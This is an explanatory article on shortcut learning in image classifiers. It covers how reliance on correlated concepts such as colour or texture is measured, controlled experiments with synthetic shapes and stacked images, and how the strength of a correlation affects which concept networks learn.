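# Correlated visual concepts as shortcuts for image classifiers, and reweighting and resampling as remedies

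## What a concept shortcut is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "triangle" or "not a triangle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their decision rule from labelled training images. That rule may differ from the one the designers intended. If nearly every triangle in the training images is red, a rule that detects red gives almost the same answers as a rule that detects triangles, but a network that relies on red will misclassify blue triangles. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The problem, or some part of it, is also called the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to its questioners'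 faces), simplicity bias, dataset bias and contextual bias.

### A thousand images

A concept here is any property of an image that a person could name and check, such as a shape, a colour or a background. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images, half of them triangles, and colour corresponds to shape in all but 20 of them. The table shows the images and the outputs of a classifier that detects only red.

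| Group | Training images | Answer of the red detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, red | 490 | triangle | 100% |
| Triangle, not red | 10 | not a triangle | 0% |
| Not a triangle, red | 10 | triangle | 0% |
| Not a triangle, not red | 490 | not a triangle | 100% |

"Triangle" is the target concept, the one the classifier should recognise. "Red" is the correlated concept, which tends to accompany the target in the training images but does not define it. A group consists of all images that share one combination of label and correlated concept, and a group label identifies an image's group. The correlation holds in the two majority groups, which have 490 images each, and breaks in the two minority groups, which have 10 counterexamples each.

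The usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no properties ranges from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Here it is (490 × 490 − 10 × 10) / (500 × 500) = 0.96.

The red detector classifies 980 of the 1,000 images correctly, an average accuracy of 98%, but it scores 0% in each minority group. On a balanced test, with equal numbers from all four groups, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

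Ordinary testing would not reveal this. Developers usually set aside a random portion of their images as a test set, so the test images have the same proportions as the training images, and the red detector again scores about 98%. A true triangle detector that errs at random on one image in fifty would get the same score. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with images of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer correlated with shape. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on images drawn in the same way cannot show which one the network uses.

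The triangle case is slightly better, because 2% of the test images are counterexamples. But someone has to annotate colour and score those images separately. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no counterexamples to score.

### What standard training minimises

During training, a loss function gives each image a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise the average of these numbers over all n training images:

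average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(output for image i, label of image i)

Every image counts equally, so every group counts in proportion to its size. For the triangles the average loss comes to

0.49 × (red triangles) + 0.01 × (non-red triangles) + 0.01 × (red non-triangles) + 0.49 × (non-red non-triangles),

where each bracket stands for the average loss within that group. The two minority groups together carry 2% of the total weight. Nothing in the formula refers to colour. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out, a network trained this way will favour the correlated concept if that concept is the easier one to learn.

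The simplest remedies change these proportions. Reweighting (or upweighting) makes chosen images, here the 20 counterexamples, count for more by multiplying their loss. Upsampling draws those images more often during training. Subsampling discards images from the large groups until all groups are the same size, which would leave 40 of the 1,000 images in the example.

### Measuring reliance on the wrong concept

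The most common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies measured separately in each group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one group for every pairing of label and correlated attribute. Its reason for using the worst group is that worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any test set made up of the same groups, whatever their proportions. Accuracy on such a test set is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them.

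Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. With standard training, accuracy on this dataset was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses as a lower bound on accuracy. First, it is measured on few images. In a group with 10 test images, a single error changes it by ten percentage points. Second, the bound holds only if the kinds of images within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species inside a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it compared.

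Average-group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which equals accuracy on a test set balanced across groups. The red detector scores 50%. This measure is steadier than worst-group accuracy, but it can be fairly high even when accuracy on one group is low.

Conflict accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on only the test images in which the two concepts suggest different labels. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both conflict accuracy and how often the classifier gives the label suggested by the correlated concept, which is a texture in that paper's images. With two classes, the second figure is redundant because every error on a conflicting image gives that label. The red detector has a conflict accuracy of 0% and gives the label suggested by colour 100% of the time.

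With ten classes, low conflict accuracy alone does not show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the classifier may be making other errors. Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to fixed network features of textured digits. When texture matched the digit only at chance during fitting, conflict accuracy was 58.9% and the classifiers followed texture in 5.1% of cases, so most errors were ordinary confusions between digits. When texture always matched the digit during fitting, conflict accuracy fell to 0.5% and the classifiers followed texture in 97.5% of cases.

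All these measures treat any use of the correlated concept as a fault. This is fair for clean triangles, where shape determines the label, but less fair when the target is hard to make out. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which both cues are noisy and correlated with each other. On these data, even the statistically optimal classifier makes some use of the less reliable cue. They therefore score a model's reliance by comparing its decisions with those of two artificial rules, one for each cue, and subtract the optimal classifier's reliance. They call the excess shortcut bias.

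Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define shortcut bias on pairs of images. Suppose the task is to detect triangles, but a classifier detects red instead. Two images with the same shape and different colours have the same true label, but the red detector labels them differently, so the pair scores −1. Two images with the same colour and different shapes have different true labels, but the red detector labels them alike, so the pair scores +1. Shortcut bias is half the difference between the two average scores, which is 1 for the red detector and 0 for a perfect triangle detector. This definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature determines the label, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut feature relative to it. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two named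 concepts than for deciding whether a shortcut exists.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers usually describe the link between "red" and "triangle" as a spurious correlation, and they disagree about what the adjective means.

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other, and they move together by chance or because a third variable drives both. Intervening on one variable tests whether it causes the other. For example, painting a triangle blue leaves it a triangle, so its colour does not cause its label. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adapts this definition to concepts, counting a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

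Ye and colleagues instead call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data come from a different source. However, their formal definition requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, which fits badly with the triangle example, where colour predicts the label in 98% of the training images. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) object in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that strength should not determine whether a correlation is spurious, since even a correlation of exactly 1 can be.

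Steinmann and colleagues prefer to define shortcuts by the designer's intention. The designer decides which features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between another feature and the label is then spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and a larger or more careful sample would show the same thing. A photographer's signature that happens to be on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others would lose its predictive value in a better sample.

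A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious by the causal standard. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. In another of their examples, most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men. A system that returns only pictures of female nurses and male chief executives reflects this stable fact, but critics could still reasonably fault it for reinforcing a stereotype.

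Bell and Wang also counted the reasons 287 machine-learning papers give for calling a correlation "spurious". Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), is harmful (80) or differs from human judgement (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

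The generalisation standard is understandably popular, since it is the only one that a test set can check. Bell and Wang complain that authors seldom say which new data they mean. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so a workable definition has to specify the new data. A spurious correlation is a link between the correlated concept and the label that holds in the training data but cannot be relied on elsewhere. For the triangles, "elsewhere" means any collection of images in which colour and shape vary independently. Colour also fails the causal standard and the designer's, so the triangles are a clear case by all three standards, though photographs are often less clear.

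### Encoded is not the same as used

A network's internal activity can contain information about colour even if its decisions don't depend on it. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, applied this method to drawings that varied in shape, texture and colour. Before any training, they could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. The weights were still random, so the network had not learned any rule that could use colour. Training the network on one property made the other two harder to read out, but accuracy on them stayed above chance.

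*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that receives three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies only the second value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe would recover the 5 and the 4 without error, yet changing either would leave the output at 9. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the same distinction in large networks between information a probe can recover and information that affects the output. It adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

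In medical images, how easily a characteristic can be recovered from a network's features can differ greatly from how much a classifier uses it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the networks' internal features that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, then refitted the classifiers that detect medical findings. Probes recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but removing sex lowered the AUROC for detecting findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop of the 24 characteristics, 0.018. These results concern only linear use, because a more flexible probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 after the removal.

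A probe that finds "red" inside a network is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Failure on non-red triangles is much stronger evidence, but it does not show that the network lacks information about shape. The internal features may contain that information while the last layer, a linear step that turns features into class scores, gives it too little weight.

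## Experiments with synthetic shapes when two concepts always agree

To find out which of two concepts a classifier relies on, researchers need test images in which the concepts disagree, and photographs rarely cover every combination. Researchers who draw the images can set shape, colour, size and position independently, train a network on a few combinations and test it on the rest. They also define the concepts themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why experiments of this kind use constructed images, where features are easier to define.

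A widely used benchmark edits photographs to give the shape of one object the surface texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds that this editing separates shape and texture imperfectly, so some images have an ambiguous shape or texture. The benchmark's 1,280 images also omit some of the possible combinations of shape and texture.

### Training images that fit either rule

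Suppose all 500 triangles in the running example are red and the 500 other shapes are not. The correlation is now 1, and there are no counterexamples. A red detector and a triangle detector would both classify every training image correctly, and "triangle" is the target only because the designer intended it. If the trained network labels a blue triangle "not a triangle", the cause must lie in the network, the training method or the look of the images, because the labels fit both rules equally well.

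Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned this situation into a general test. They named it after the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which psychologists use to check whether people can change the rule they use to sort cards. They number the values of each concept, for example colours 1 to 3 and shapes 1 to 3, and arrange all the combinations in a grid. The training images come only from the diagonal, where the colour and shape have the same number, and that number is the label.

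After training, the network classifies images from the whole grid. If a small blue triangle combines size 1, shape 2 and colour 3, an answer of 1 points to reliance on size, 2 to shape and 3 to colour. For K concepts with L values each, Scimeca and colleagues define

unbiased accuracy for concept k = (1/L^K) × Σ P(answer = value of concept k),

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations and P is the probability that the network's answer for an image of that combination equals the value of concept k.

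A network that answers by colour alone scores 100% for colour. Its answer also matches the shape whenever the colour and shape have the same number. Each colour shares its number with one of the L shapes, so the network scores 1/L for shape. With three colours and three shapes, the numbers match in 3 of the 9 cells, or 33%. In the triangle example, L is 2, so the red detector scores 50% for shape, the same as its accuracy on a balanced test.

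Random guessing also gives 1/L, so a score of 33% for shape only indicates reliance on colour if the score for colour is close to 100%. No network can reach 100% for two concepts at once, because the concepts require different answers for images off the diagonal.

### Colour before size, shape and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues took their shapes from dSprites, a public collection of simple figures on a black background. It contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, a total of 737,280 images. They added four colours (white, red, green and blue), which brought the total to 2,949,120. For the main experiment they used three values each of colour, size, shape and orientation, made all four agree in the training images, and let position vary at random. They also merged orientations that look the same, such as a square before and after a quarter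 turn.

The experiments used three kinds of network, each trained from ten random starting points. The first was a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers. The second was ResNet-20, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The third was a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

All three networks scored close to 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the Vision Transformer scored about 33% for each of the other concepts, which is what reliance on colour alone would produce. ResNet-20 also made some use of the other concepts, most of size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size took its place and the order of the rest stayed the same.

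Three very different architectures produced the same order, and the random starting point made little difference, so the order probably depends at least partly on the concepts themselves. It may not hold for other images, though. Red, green and blue figures on black differ in every pixel of the figure, while orientation depends on how distant pixels relate to one another. Three similar shades of red might well have ranked lower.

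Scimeca and colleagues applied the same design to UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They reduced each concept to two values and trained networks on faces in which all three agreed. Unbiased accuracy was generally highest for ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, but no concept dominated as colour had. They conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour, although the experiment does not separate skin colour from other visible differences between the groups.

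They also suspect that the networks used an unlabelled fourth cue, because none of the three concepts accounts for the 100% accuracy on the diagonal. But this result doesn't require a fourth cue, because a network that took a majority vote of the three concepts would classify every diagonal face correctly and still score only 75% for each concept.

### Two explanations for the order

Scimeca and colleagues looked for the reason in the surface that the training loss forms over the space of possible parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training on the diagonal hardly ever produces a network that relies on orientation, so they obtained one by training ResNet-20 on the whole grid with labels that followed orientation. They did the same for the other concepts.

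They then found that the loss surface was flatter and wider around the colour solutions than around the orientation solutions. To measure each solution's basin of attraction, they shifted the network away from the solution, retrained it, and recorded how large the shift had to be before the retrained network no longer relied on the same concept. Networks shifted far from a colour solution still returned to colour, and those shifted from the other solutions ended up at colour more often as the shift grew. Finally, they traced a path of near-zero training loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, and the networks along it relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

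Colour solutions thus seem to take up more of the parameter space than the others. To explain why, Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Because this cannot be computed in general, they approximated it with the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet-20 variant that could learn a concept with a training error below 1%.

| Concept | Order of preference | Parameters needed | Order of basin size |
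|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

According to the theory they draw on, a network with random parameters computes a given function of complexity K with a probability of at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. Simple functions would then fill most of the parameter space, and training would be more likely to end at one of them.

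The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The parameter counts give the same order as the networks' preference, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The basin sizes do not, because they rank shape ahead of size. Training also does not draw parameters at random. The counts come from the same family of networks whose preference they are meant to explain, so they may show only that colour is easy for ResNets to learn. The estimates cover only the four dSprites concepts, not the faces.

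A better test would change the complexity of a concept and see whether the network's choice changes as predicted. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, did this with coloured handwritten digits. They assume that a network ends up with the rule that minimises

length of the rule + N × (extra bits per image needed to correct the rule's predictions),

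where N is the number of training images. A short but unreliable rule wins when N is small, and a long but reliable one when N is large. The images also carried a small watermark, and drawing it from a larger set of patterns made the watermark rule longer. Across all their settings, the predicted value of N at which networks would switch rules had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed value.

This is much stronger support, though it relies on a similar stand-in for simplicity. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how much data a network needs to learn it, so "simple" still partly means "easy for this network". Their switches also depend on the concepts differing in how well they predict the label. If both concepts predict it perfectly, the second term is zero for both, and the formula favours the shorter rule however many images there are.

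The design of the network may also matter. Earlier findings trace the preference for simple functions to ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative values inside a network with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on these findings by tuning such components to the task. The tuned components worked better in several cases of shortcut learning, but on ordinary image tasks the best ones were nearly identical to the standard ones.

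### What happens to the losing concept

A year before Scimeca and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen had found a less computationally intensive way to predict which concept a network would rely on. They checked how well a probe could read each concept from the network before any training. Their 100,000 drawings combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours at different positions and angles. In untrained versions of both AlexNet and the larger ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

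They then trained the networks on images in which two concepts always agreed and the third was irrelevant. When shape agreed with colour, a probe applied after training could read colour almost perfectly but shape considerably less well. When shape agreed with texture, shape was easier to read than texture. In both cases, the concept that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before it.

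When two concepts both predicted every label, training could make the one the model relied on less harder to decode than it was before training. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's layers when the model was trained on images where shape and colour always agreed. It also happened to texture in one layer when texture and shape always agreed. In many cases, though, a probe could still recover part of the information.

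These measurements show what a network encodes. Hermann and Lampinen kept the two concepts in agreement in their validation images too, so their experiment does not show how the networks would have classified a shape in the wrong colour. Scimeca and colleagues' off-diagonal tests do show this, and both studies found that networks favour colour over shape.

Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are known to classify objects by texture rather than shape, whereas the networks trained on these drawings favored shape. Shape was also easier to decode than texture before training. The order evidently depends on the textures used, so a result for one set of textures is weak evidence about another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied this question with similar images, but with simpler textures and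 unrotated shapes. As its title indicates, complexity is one of several influences on what a network represents.

### Digits stacked on photographs

In the experiments described so far, both concepts belong to the same object. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, put them in separate halves of the image, one above the other. The upper half is a handwritten digit from MNIST and the lower half is a small photograph of an object from CIFAR-10, both standard datasets. Images in one class always show a 0 above a car, and images in the other always show a 1 above a truck. There were 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

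Shah and colleagues randomised one half of the image at a time to see which half a network relies on. For example, they replaced the digit with one drawn at random from either class, so that it no longer predicted the label. If a network relies only on the digit, its accuracy then falls to 50%, while randomising the photograph leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) all behaved in this way. Randomising the photograph left their internal scores for the two classes essentially unchanged, so their confidence did not fall either. The photographs did contain enough information to tell the classes apart, since GoogLeNet classified 95.4% of them correctly when the cars and trucks were the only cue available.

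That figure might partly reflect a difference in accuracy, since the digits allowed 100% accuracy and the photographs did not. Shah and colleagues removed this difference by using artificial data in which each concept was a single number. For a simple concept, one threshold separated the two classes. For a complex concept, the classes alternated in several bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. Networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex concepts alone. When the data also contained a simple concept, the networks used only that one, even alongside 249 complex concepts.

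Shah and colleagues tried two common methods for making networks more reliable, and neither helped. They combined several independently trained networks, but each had learned the same simple concept. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, but the complex concepts still had no influence.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a small feed-forward network. He made the test stricter by replacing one half of each image with a half from the opposite class, rather than randomising it, so that a network relying on that half should be wrong every time. Swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. Training with Muon, a newer algorithm that might have been expected to pick up weaker signals, did not change this.

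Yunis found a way to make the network use the photographs. After each round of training, he identified the directions in the network's weights that carried most of its activity, then trained a new network that could not use them. The first networks had detected digits, but after enough rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 60% of cases. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, and the method failed on larger image networks. Still, the result confirms that the network could learn to use the photographs, even though ordinary training did not lead it to do so.

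Researchers now also use the stacked images to test networks that learn without labels. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls the images the standard test of simplicity bias, but points out that a classifier fitted on top of such a network will favour the digits even if the network has learned to represent both halves, because the digits are more predictive and vary more.

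### Whole objects in a scene

Single figures and stacked halves are a long way from a photograph with several objects in it. CLEVR-Hans, a dataset by Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, is closer. Its images are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in size, colour, material and position, and a class depends on a combination of objects. The version with three classes has 3,000 training images for each:

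| Class | Rule | Accompanying concept in training | In the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | Its colour is random |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | It is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

A convolutional network based on ResNet-34 classified 99.55% of the validation images correctly, where the accompanying concepts were still present, but only 70.34% of the test images. The grey cube caused nearly all of this drop. The metal sphere caused little of it, even though its material was just as constant in training. The network again favoured colour, this time over a rule that involves two objects.

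Stammer and colleagues tried to correct the network by showing it during training which objects mattered. Test accuracy rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%. The network did attend more to the right objects, but the grey colour and the cube shape occupy the same pixels, so directing attention to those pixels doesn't separate the two concepts.

A second system first listed the shape, size, colour and material of every object and then classified the list. Because colour and shape were separate entries, the system could have ignored colour. It did better, classifying 81.71% of the test images correctly, but only 52.98% of those in class 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) reached more than 98% accuracy on every part of the same dataset with a system that was given the class rules. The systems of Stammer and colleagues therefore evidently went wrong in learning the rule rather than in recognising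 the objects.

With seven classes instead of three, the convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 96.09% on validation images to 84.50% on test images. Stammer and colleagues suggest this happened because large grey cubes can also appear in scenes of other classes, as long as the rest of the class 1 combination is missing. More classes mean more of these counterexamples, which make grey a less reliable sign of class 1.

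### Without counterexamples

In the strict diagonal design, the two concepts agree in every training image, so reweighting and resampling cannot help. If every triangle is red and nothing else is, two of the four groups are empty: triangles that are not red, and red shapes that are not triangles. There are no images in these groups to reweight or upsample, and subsampling all groups to the size of the smallest would discard the whole training set. A developer in this position needs new images or some other source of information about which concept is the target.

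The order of preference in these experiments cannot be carried over to a dataset with even a few counterexamples, because a network that relies on colour then makes mistakes during training, which the loss penalises. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) shows a sharp change of this kind in a simulation that used lists of numbers instead of images. Longer training made the model rely more on the shortcut when the correlation was perfect, but moved it towards the correct rule when the correlation was 0.95 or lower.

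Much of the recent work therefore uses concepts that don't always agree. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two training algorithms on the stacked digits and photographs, but with a digit that is only 95% correlated with the label. Park and colleagues vary how reliably a texture accompanies an object, and include newer networks such as ConvNeXt, Swin, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, some of them pretrained on very large image collections. Pretrained networks might not share the preferences of the networks above, most of which started from random parameters. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied images could make a complex concept easier to learn, so that a network adopts it with less data.

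## Experiments that vary the strength of the correlation

Counterexamples penalise a network that relies on colour, but their number alone does not determine whether the network learns to detect triangles instead. Some researchers have raised the correlation in steps, while others have changed the concepts, the amount of data or the length of training.

### The match probability

Most of these experiments set a match probability p, the share of training images in which the correlated concept points to the correct label. In the triangle example, colour agrees with shape in 980 of 1,000 images, so p = 0.98. With K classes, p = 1/K means no correlation, because a concept unrelated to the label still matches it in 1/K of the images. A cue with p = 0.5 is therefore useless with two classes, but with ten classes it is right five times as often as chance.

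Park and colleagues convert p into mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the texture T reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Y;T) = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The formula assumes that all classes are equally common and that a mismatched texture is equally likely to be any of the others. It gives 0 bits when p = 1/K and log₂K bits when p = 1. For the triangles it gives 0.86 bits out of a possible 1. Information grows faster as p approaches 1. With ten classes, raising p from 0.10 to 0.75 adds 1.72 bits, and raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.60.

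### Textures that match the object more or less often

Park and colleagues trained whole networks in some experiments and, in others, kept a network's features fixed and fitted only a simple classifier on top. The fixed-feature results show how easily a new classifier picks up a shortcut from existing features, but not how the network learned those features.

The simplest images showed four shapes in four textures, with shape as the target, and all of the network's weights were trained. When texture strongly predicted the label, a small convolutional network correctly classified 89.4% of matched images, where texture and shape were paired as in training, but only 5.6% of conflicting images. A small transformer scored 100.0% and 3.8%. Training the convolutional network first on images with random textures raised its accuracy on conflicting images to 81.2% and lowered its accuracy on matched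 images only slightly, to 87.7%.

Park and colleagues fully trained a small convolutional network on textured digits at one value of p, then trained it for one more epoch (a single pass through the training images) on images with a strong texture shortcut. Conflict accuracy was 63.3% for a starting p of 0.25, 12.5% for 0.75 and 3.2% for 1. A small attention-based network was much more robust, with 95.4% for a starting p of 0.25 and 48.0% for 1.

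The next table shows fixed-feature results for ten digits, averaged over ten sets of features from raw pixels, untrained networks and pretrained networks.

| p | Information (bits) | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Answers that follow texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
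| 1.00 | 3.32 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Conflict accuracy falls at every step, but almost two-thirds of the drop occurs between 0.75 and 1. The uneven information scale explains only part of this, since the loss per bit is still about twice as large in that interval. The table has no values between 0.75 and 1, where the triangle example lies, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly there.

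Poor image quality was no substitute for counterexamples. When the texture always matched but the images were degraded, conflict accuracy was only 3.8%.

Park and colleagues also laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, one texture for each of the ten classes. This time they used both methods:

| p | Fixed features: conflict accuracy | Fixed features: follows texture | Full training: conflict accuracy | Full training: follows texture |
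|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.25 | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At p = 0.50, the fully trained networks already followed the texture in more than half of the conflicting images, compared with 18.3% for the classifiers on fixed features. The two columns come from different networks, so they are only roughly comparable. The gap probably arises because most of the fixed features came from pretrained networks, which make objects easier to recognise. The fully trained networks classified only 30.5% of conflicting images correctly even when texture was useless. In the digit experiment, too, conflict accuracy at low p was higher for features from which a linear classifier could identify shape well.

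The benefit of a weak early correlation did not last. After one epoch on shortcut-rich images, the conflict accuracy of the networks that had started at p = 0.10 fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and they classified by texture in 82.7% of cases. After 48 epochs, every network classified by texture every time. The better result with random textures on simple shapes may depend on the shapes or on the amount of later training.

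Conflict accuracy was also lower when the overlay was stronger. With fixed features and p = 1, it was 28.2% for a faint texture and 7.8% for a strong one, although both textures predicted the label perfectly.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a feature that ordinary datasets mix together. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A faint texture and a strong one can be equally predictive, but the strong one is more available.

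To set each property independently, they built artificial data from two numbers, z_c for the core feature (the target) and z_s for the possible shortcut. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so its sign gives the correct label with a probability that depends on μ. For a predictivity of 0.9, μ is 1.28. The network does not see the two numbers directly. It receives 100 input values,

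x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. A larger α_s makes the shortcut take up more of the variation in the input without making it any more reliable. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability in a second way, by passing a feature through layers of a random network so that it became harder to recover.

The experiments used an eight-layer network and kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the core and shortcut features were equally predictive, the network favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, it did so even if that feature was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification produced a clear shortcut bias. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with only linear components had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units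 was enough to produce it.

In images, a factor much smaller than 64 was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and encoded one feature in the colour of each shape. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a ResNet-18 network was biased towards the circle even if the square was the better predictor.

They found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. When they kept the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and raised that of the background, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these images. The background therefore affects the classifier partly through its size and colour, not just through its correlation with the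 label.

Hermann and colleagues construct their data so that predictivity and availability are independent, but the two may not stay independent during training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in a model and found that availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label.

### When the target is harder to learn

Another way to change the balance is to make one concept harder to compute. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, did this with parity functions, which multiply together the values at certain positions in a list of +1s and −1s. The more positions a parity function uses, the harder it is for a network to learn. In one setting, the label was the product of ten values and the correlated feature was the product of four others. The two agreed with probability λ, the match probability p for two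 classes.

Qiu and colleagues trained a small network on fresh examples at every step, so that it could not memorise them, and measured how long it took to learn the target. The correlation made little difference up to about λ = 0.8, but training time rose sharply beyond that. Simpler correlated features caused longer delays, but even a feature nearly as complex as the target slowed learning. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the target perfectly.

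Their theory explains the delay by the errors that remain once part of the network has learned the correlated feature. Suppose this part assigns a probability of λ to the label that the feature suggests, which is the best it can do without the target. The remaining error is then 1 − λ on each agreeing example and λ on each conflicting one. Agreeing examples make up a share λ of the data and conflicting ones a share 1 − λ, so each kind contributes λ(1 − λ) to the signal for learning the target. The total is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 when there is no correlation. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of

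4λ(1 − λ).

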